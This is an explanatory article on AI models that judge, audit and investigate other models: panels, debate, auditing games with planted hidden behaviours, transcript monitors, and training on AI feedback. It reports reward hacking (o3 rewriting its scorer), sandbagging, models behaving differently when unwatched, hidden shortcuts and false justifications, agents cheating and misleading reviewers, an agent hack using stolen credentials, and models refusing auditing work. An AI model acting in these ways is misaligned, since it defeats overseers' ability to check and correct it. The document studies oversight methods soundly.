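Parts of this loop already occur. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, that model marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Kohli avoided RewardBench's successor because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some of its labels and the panel included models from both families.

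### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

In the same experiment, each model used as the answer key marked some correct answers from more accurate models as wrong, and so underrated those models. Human labels can correct for such errors, but if the judge is no better than the model under test, using it can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The problem largely disappears when checking is easier than solving. A computer can run a program against a set of tests without being able to write the program. It can also check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however advanced the model that wrote it. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and a proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement captures the original question.

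No such check exists for a treatment plan or a long-term forecast. The judge needs roughly the same knowledge as the stronger model, and it may accept a fluent mistake. The hospital's summaries can be partly checked. A weaker judge with the doctor's report can look for missing allergies but may miss a subtle change in the meaning of a diagnosis.

### The case for panels and debate

Testers rarely know in advance which judge is best, so supporters of panels can argue that it is unfair to compare a panel with its best member. Of Kohli's nine judges, Qwen3 32B was the best on the first set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The nine averaged 67.5% accuracy on the first set, so the majority vote's 72.0% was an improvement over picking one at random. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though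 some remained. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel did best on a set of safety questions where the frontier models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, with 71.3% against 68.0% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Disagreement within a panel also helps identify likely errors. The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right on 91% of unanimous cases but only 63% of split ones. A hospital could therefore have a physician review the split cases first, though it would still need to check some of the unanimous ones.

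Bigger panels also need more human labels to calibrate. Seven judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce 128 patterns of votes, and learning what each pattern means requires examples of each. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) found in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that simpler methods, such as calibrating the average vote, had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. If one judge is clearly the strongest, a panel may add almost nothing. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Letting judges debate was no better than using the strongest of them alone.

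A different kind of debate gives a weaker judge arguments from stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems whose answers a program could mark. In one pairing, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of the logic problems, judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. In one setup, the judge saw only the stronger model's argument for its answer. In the other, a critic using the same stronger model also said whether it agreed and why.

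Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. There was no measurable benefit in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. One critique without rebuttals gave nearly the full benefit, so the useful part was an independent objection that the judge could verify.

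Elasky and colleagues' review of earlier work is consistent with this. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote evidence that the judge couldn't see, and less when the judge already had all the evidence. In one comparison, every oversight method became less successful as the model being overseen grew stronger.

Very weak judges may need a simpler format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. With one pair of models, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% compared with debate but slightly lowered those of stronger judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) relies less on argument and accepts an answer only if it passes checks, each with a known limit on the chance of letting a false claim through. Extra checks lower the risk further only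 if they don't all miss the same false claims.

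## Can AI agents investigate another model and its records?

An investigator agent tries to find out what is wrong with another model by choosing its own questions, whereas a model judge grades answers to questions that someone else chose. The agent can question the model directly or read transcripts of the model's past work. A fixed set of tests, by contrast, finds only the kinds of fault its writers thought to look for.

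The agent starts an investigation by asking broad questions and reading the replies for anything odd. It then forms a hypothesis, asks questions that could disprove it, and revises it to fit the answers. The agent repeats these steps until it reaches its limit on time or text, then reports what it found.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's investigation of a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. The agent then used a tool that had the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, and some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent therefore tested how the model treated users from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 29 of 32 runs with this tool.

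### Games with a hidden fault

To measure how good an investigator is, researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often the investigator finds it. They call this an auditing game. An ordinary model doesn't work for this because nobody has a full list of its faults. In an early game, three of four human teams found a model's hidden goal. Unlike people, who can't play the same game again once they know the answer, an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like.

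Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports how three kinds of agent performed in such games. The first, an investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In the game that the human teams had played, it succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

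That is less than independent attempts could achieve. If ten copies each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). Either the copies tended to make the same mistakes or the combining step sometimes discarded the right answer.

The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from a model without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, without being told which fault to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by collecting many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

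The 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar case, because Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game. The agents have also found behavior that nobody planted. During the audit of Claude Opus 4, the third agent identified that the model's conversations could drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool in which an auditor model turns a short written scenario into a conversation with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcript. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), runs on 14 leading models with 111 starting scenarios drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI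 research. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders can see the results as neutral.

### Which tools help an investigator?

One game is a weak basis for general conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery, and some were subtle, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

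The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A model judge counted the run as a success if any of the guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
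| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model under test continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity to make honest answers more likely.

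The whole gain from the three best tools comes from the helper model, which writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the results. Without a helper, the investigator used the tools badly or ignored them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

Some tools made the investigator worse. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Petri's summaries helped the investigator find some behaviours but distracted it from others. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that didn't, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

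An investigator can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that even when a tool surfaces evidence, an agent may not be able to use it.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper did best on the models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% in one group. These models were trained on 40,000 documents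 about their own hidden habit, so a tool that makes them continue raw text probably leads them to reproduce some of that material. A commercial model whose fault arose by accident would have no such documents to reproduce.

Studies disagree on whether looking inside the model helps. Anthropic found interpretability tools key to winning its 2025 game. In AuditBench, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession, and never matched the best tools that work through text alone. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model available, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools. When the UK's AI Security Institute looked for models that deliberately underperformed, prompting failed and methods that read the models' internal activity were more promising,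 so the best tool seems to depend on the fault.

### Was the planted fault there at all?

A failed search counts against an investigator only if the model has the fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models before using them in their experiment. They wrote prompts meant to trigger each documented behaviour. They decided in advance that a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies, and that its rate had to exceed the unaltered model's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval.

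Only seven of the 13 models met both conditions. The six that failed included the model that was secretly loyal to Russia, the one that deferred to mistaken users, and the one that flattered.

If a model barely shows its planted behaviour, the success rate reflects the quality of the planting as well as the investigator's skill. Suppose an investigator succeeds in 35% of runs across 13 models, but six of the models barely show their planted behaviour and all the successes come from the other seven. Its success rate on those seven is 65% (0.35 × 13/7). Like the unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym, such models lower every investigator's score and shrink the differences between tools.

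This correction can't simply be applied to the scores in the table above, because Kane and colleagues screened smaller models built on Qwen3 14B, while the scores come from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues measured all 56 Llama models and found that each showed its behaviour more strongly than the unaltered model. The Qwen versions of flattery and self-promotion failed the screen, but the investigator reliably found both behaviours in the Llama versions through chat alone.

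The screen may also be too strict for some behaviours. A model that favoured Russia in a third of its policy answers would have a serious fault but still fail the screen. The flattery in AuditBench is supposed to be "sensible and appropriate", but Kane and colleagues had their judge look for unwarranted praise of poor work, so a model could flatter as intended and still fail. The screen is therefore good evidence that some of the Qwen models are poor targets, but it doesn't show that nearly half of AuditBench is broken. Researchers should report success rates separately for the models whose planted behaviour has been confirmed.

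### Faults that don't exist

AuditBench can't show how often an investigator reports a fault in a sound model, because all 56 of its models have a planted fault. Its scoring is also lenient, since a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses.

False accusations become a serious problem when developers train investigators to find faults. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for conversations that a judge found concerning, and then for correctly deciding whether a behaviour was present. Both rewards taught the investigator to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

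Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. To keep false accusations rare, Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no planted behaviour, which made up half of the training in their best version. The trained Haiku then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's real audit procedure that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms, since an auditor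 that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### When the model recognises the test

Questioning a model may not show an investigator how the model behaves elsewhere, because it may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that models can often detect a test from artificial details in the set-up, despite researchers' efforts to make tests look real.

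Kane and colleagues showed how an audit can fail for this reason. They trained five models to misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their replies. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They then tried ten methods of getting the models to reveal their habits, such as starting a confession for the model to finish. They collected 100 replies per method from each model and from five similar models with no hidden habit. The rates of replies that appeared to reveal a hidden habit were indistinguishable between the two groups.

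An investigator would have seen the fault if it had told the model that nobody was checking, so the difficulty is guessing the trigger. The results show that such a fault can occur and that a clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They don't measure how often such faults occur in commercial models, because Kane and colleagues built these models for the study.

Making the test more realistic should help, but current investigators are bad at it. In Rosu and Wang's experiment, the trained auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 and Opus 4.6 scored 13.1, both far below their scores for audit quality. The second version of Petri included realism measures, and Anthropic made an add-on called Dish for the third. Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in actual use, so the model has fewer artificial details to notice.

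Another approach does not require finding the trigger. Kane and colleagues briefly trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more readily than one that didn't. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed their screen from the unaltered model.

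The method also worked on Qwen3.6 35B, which naturally tends to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model. But the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before looking for it and needs permission to train the model. Nobody has yet measured how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

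### Reading the records

Investigators can also read transcripts of work that a model has already done. If the work was real, they don't need to stage a test, which the model might recognise. However, they can't ask follow-up questions and must rely on what the transcript recorded.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had people label transcripts of AI agents working on its technical tasks. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports how well language models could detect two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for instance to hide a dangerous ability.

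The reading model, or auditor, gives each transcript a suspicion score, and testers review transcripts that score above a chosen threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts (a 5% false alarm rate), the best auditors in 2025 caught 80–90% of the misbehaviour. Seeing the agent's written reasoning helped a great deal in detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because reward hacking is visible in the code an agent writes, while a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest failure.

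Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one clear case, OpenAI's o3 had changed the function that scored its work so that the work always passed, and every auditor recognised this as reward hacking.

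The sandbagging figure is less certain to hold outside the dataset. Researchers produced most of these transcripts by telling models to sabotage a task, then removing the instruction from the models' reasoning. METR warns that the dataset has few natural examples of misbehaviour and that these lack variety.

Two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the job. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different instruction would have worked, but they kept close to METR's original wording to keep the results comparable. A company that upgrades its AI auditor could have the same problem. It should count any transcript the auditor refuses to read as unread, because counting it as clean would make the system look safer even though monitoring had stopped.

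### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 90% of them and has a 5% false alarm rate would flag 90 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 15% of those 585 flags would be right, even though the auditor would classify about 95% of all transcripts correctly.

The rarer the misbehaviour, the worse this gets:

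| Share of the 10,000 transcripts that are bad | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Low rates of misconduct are realistic. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* describes a study in which Claude agents researched how to train other models. A later check classified 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) as cheating. The auditor in the example would catch about 35 of these and wrongly flag about 78 other runs.

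The flags still save work, since people would read 585 transcripts instead of 10,000. But ten of the 9,415 transcripts that the auditor passed are bad. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also cause more false alarms. Hall and Thompson therefore don't consider the models they tested a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but they do consider them extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

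Estimating prevalence is easier because it needs only the total. The Rogan-Gladen correction for a judge's errors turns the 5.85% of transcripts flagged into the right answer:

(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

However, this calculation depends heavily on the false alarm rate when the behaviour is rare. If the false alarm rate is actually 6%, the auditor flags 684 transcripts. Testers who still assume 5% will then estimate that 2.2% of transcripts are bad, more than double the true share. When the behaviour is common, the same mistake only raises an estimate from 20% to 21%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless transcripts with human labels.

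If people can read the 585 flagged transcripts, they can avoid this problem. They would confirm that 90 are bad, and dividing 90 by the auditor's 90% catch rate gives a total of 100 bad transcripts. This calculation doesn't use the false alarm rate, and an error in the catch rate has a limited effect. If the auditor really catches only 80%, people would confirm 80 bad transcripts, still divide by 90%, and estimate a total of 89 when the true total is 100.

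An auditor that misses some transcripts is good enough for a company that wants to know whether reward hacking has become more common since its last release. But a company that needs to know whether any of its agents broke into an outside system can't rely on it, because the auditor may have missed the only transcript that shows the break-in.

### AI analysts on a real case

After its agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the text to 10,000 novels. To read it all in their six days on site, the three researchers would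 each have had to read the equivalent of about 550 novels a day.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading and often directed further agents of their own. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there were other errors it never caught.

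The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. When the researchers had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had received approval from "the board", a message board that the agents in the attack used to talk to one another.

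GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and it might have judged them too favorably. METR also considered whether the analysts might be deliberately misleading it. It found no specific case of lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

The analysts' work was hard to check. They produced well over a thousand pages, which were often difficult to understand, and failed to highlight the most important findings. Quotations from transcripts made little sense without the long stretch of activity around them. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Albergotti.

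The auditor's good results on METR's labelled transcripts came from a different job, so they don't contradict this experience. The auditor sorted single transcripts into categories that people had defined, and researchers could count its errors against human labels. The analysts in this case had to work out what had happened across more than a thousand transcripts, and nobody had a correct account to compare theirs with. Omissions are especially hard to spot in this kind of work, because a reader of the summary can't see what it left out.

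Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI "came up short" in a real-world test. METR's judgement is more mixed. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. But it says a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

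## Does feedback from models make models better?

Developers can use a model's verdicts to remove faults in several ways. The simplest leaves the model unchanged. For example, the hospital's system writes a few summaries of each report, and a judge chooses which one to send. Developers can also have the judge filter training data, so the model learns only from examples that pass. They can train on preferences, where a judge picks the better of two answers many thousands of times and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Or they can have an agent do the whole job by proposing a fix, trying it, reading the score and trying again.

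Even an imperfect judge can help a lot. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain a dangerous omission, and the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. If the hospital discards every flagged summary, without a physician reading any of the 100, it keeps 72 sound ones and 2 dangerous ones. The share of dangerous summaries falls from 20% to 2.7%.

### Where training on AI feedback began

Early chatbots learned from people who compared pairs of answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic let a model take over the comparisons that concerned harm, while people still supplied those for helpfulness. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers,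 and a model judge chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then trained the chatbot to write answers that scored highly.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared feedback from AI and from humans in *RLAIF* (2023). Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI preferences to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human preferences. AI feedback therefore worked about as well as human feedback on a task that the AI giving the feedback could do competently.

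Training models on feedback from other models is now routine. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, judged mainly by GPT-4o. Many developers skip the separate preference model and use direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Filtering training examples may matter just as much as collecting preferences. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces those properties mainly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, so they depend heavily on which examples the filter keeps.

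### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 doctors' reports. It sets aside 600 for development, 200 for choosing between versions and 200 for a final test. All the reports on one patient go into the same group, because otherwise a test report could closely resemble one the model trained on. Neither staff nor agents may open the final 200.

The current model summarises the development reports, and a judge with access to the reports flags any allergies missing from the summaries. Staff read the flagged cases and notice that most of the missing allergies appear in the doctor's narrative and not in the allergy list. A language model proposes fixes, such as a new instruction or extra training. For the training, the summariser writes eight summaries of each development report, and the judge keeps those that pass every check.

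Each candidate version then summarises the 200 selection reports. The hospital measures readability and accuracy here as well, since a model could avoid omitting allergies by copying out the whole report. The hospital picks the best version overall.

After the new model has been chosen, it and the old model summarise the final 200 reports, and physicians grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the judge found omissions in 1% of the new model's summaries during development, but the physicians find them in 12 of 200, or 6%, compared with 20% for the old model. The fix worked, but the omission rate to report is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 10%. If 6% is still too high and the staff study those 12 failures to design the next fix, the 200 reports become development material, and the next cycle needs new reports for its final test.

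### Why the training score stops being a fair measure

Some of the gap between 1% and 6% can come from luck. If developers try 150 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen version on a fresh test removes this error.

The judge's blind spots cause a problem that is harder to fix. After the hospital discards every flagged summary, the same judge will find nothing wrong with the 74 that remain, if it repeats its verdicts. The measured rate of faulty summaries will be 0%, although the true rate is 2.7%. The usual correction for a judge's errors doesn't help, because the old error rates no longer apply. It would give (0 − 0.1) / 0.8, or −12.5%. Testers can at least tell from an impossible result that something has changed, but in a real training run the score may stay in a believable range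 and give them no such clue.

Stronger optimisation can make the model worse in absolute terms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large preference model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the small judges. The small judges' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers selected the best of n answers, the true gain followed this formula:

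true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model usually writes, α is the initial value of the judge's signal, and β is the rate at which the judge's errors reduce that value as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 4 answers gains 0.64, the best of 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 10,000 gains only 0.81. Larger judges, and judges trained on more data, stayed reliable under more selection. The "truth" was itself a model, so the experiment shows how a weak judge differs from a stronger one, which may not be exactly how either differs from people.

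Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this reward hacking in 2022, when overtrained models added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. In a more serious case, Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings because a judge rewarded them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. His complaint is an impression rather than a measurement, but this kind of training would be expected to produce such behavior.

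### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this works because training normally rewards the final result and affects the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning can therefore still reveal an intention that would lose the model reward if it appeared in the answer.

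*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, although much of the change was in how often the model mentioned them.

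Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company's safety report, which says Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use what the monitors find to repair its training environments. If a monitor detects a model editing the file that scores its work, developers can lock the file, and the model never learns that hiding the attempt is rewarded. The drawback is that developers have to leave some evidence of bad behaviour out of training.

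Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is honest, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by planted hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints. A judge may believe such justifications. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor missed more with the reasoning, and Exame notes other tests in which reading the reasoning helped the monitor.

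### What happens after many rounds?

If each model is trained on text from the previous one, small losses can accumulate. Suppose one patient record in 1,000 mentions a certain rare allergy, and a model writes 1,000 artificial records at the same rate. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it (0.999^1000). If none does, a model trained only on those records will never write about the allergy, and neither will its successors.

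In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write the next model's training data, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

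Discarding the old data is the main problem. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error after ten generations is ten times that of the first. If the new data is added to the old, the error after ten generations is at most about 1.55 times that of the first, and it stays below 1.65 times however long the process continues. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

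A reliable check can turn a model's own output into useful training data, but neither result above involved checking the generated text. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models write many solutions to maths and programming problems, then trained the models on those that reached the known answer or passed the tests. This worked better than training on solutions written by people. Further rounds helped in maths, but in programming most of the gain came from the first round and more rounds made the model worse. Developers therefore need a held-out test after each round to know when to stop, even with a reliable check.

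Without an outside check, a model's own output can reinforce its faults. Consistency training, for instance, which teaches a model to respond the same way when someone rewords a prompt, can entrench misbehaviour the model already has. When one model also writes the expected answers, as in the Augmentin example, every round will teach the mistake again.

### Agents that design the fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents run the cycle. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, privacy violations, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful). For each failure, they picked an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

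Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor rejected code that used benchmark questions or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the agent planned its next attempt. Of the methods, 74% trained the small model partly on its own outputs.

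A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 38%, although the ordinary average is 53%. A method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception.

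Those are training scores, so the held-out results matter more. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost every failure in conversations run by Petri, the auditing tool. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The held-out results are good evidence of real repairs, although Petri's auditor and judge are also language models.

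For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

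The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers each submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%, but the 20% appears to be an average over the human ideas, and the best of them closed at least 51%. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so this arrangement is attractive even if the agents' ideas are no better.

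The agents also cheated in 39 of the study's runs. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, they imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans (some runs involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 runs, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the count could miss cheating that this model doesn't recognise in its own work.

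In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is a training score and probably overstates how well the method works.

An earlier Anthropic project tested whether agents could find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000. But measuring that gap requires correct labels, which nobody has when weak supervision is the only option.

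### What "well-characterized" leaves out

In the second version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". The new word limits the claim to failures that somebody has already noticed, defined and built a quick test for. It excludes failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. It also excludes failures that appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, since a single experiment on these may take longer than the 48 hours each agent in the study had to search for a fix. Chen and colleagues checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

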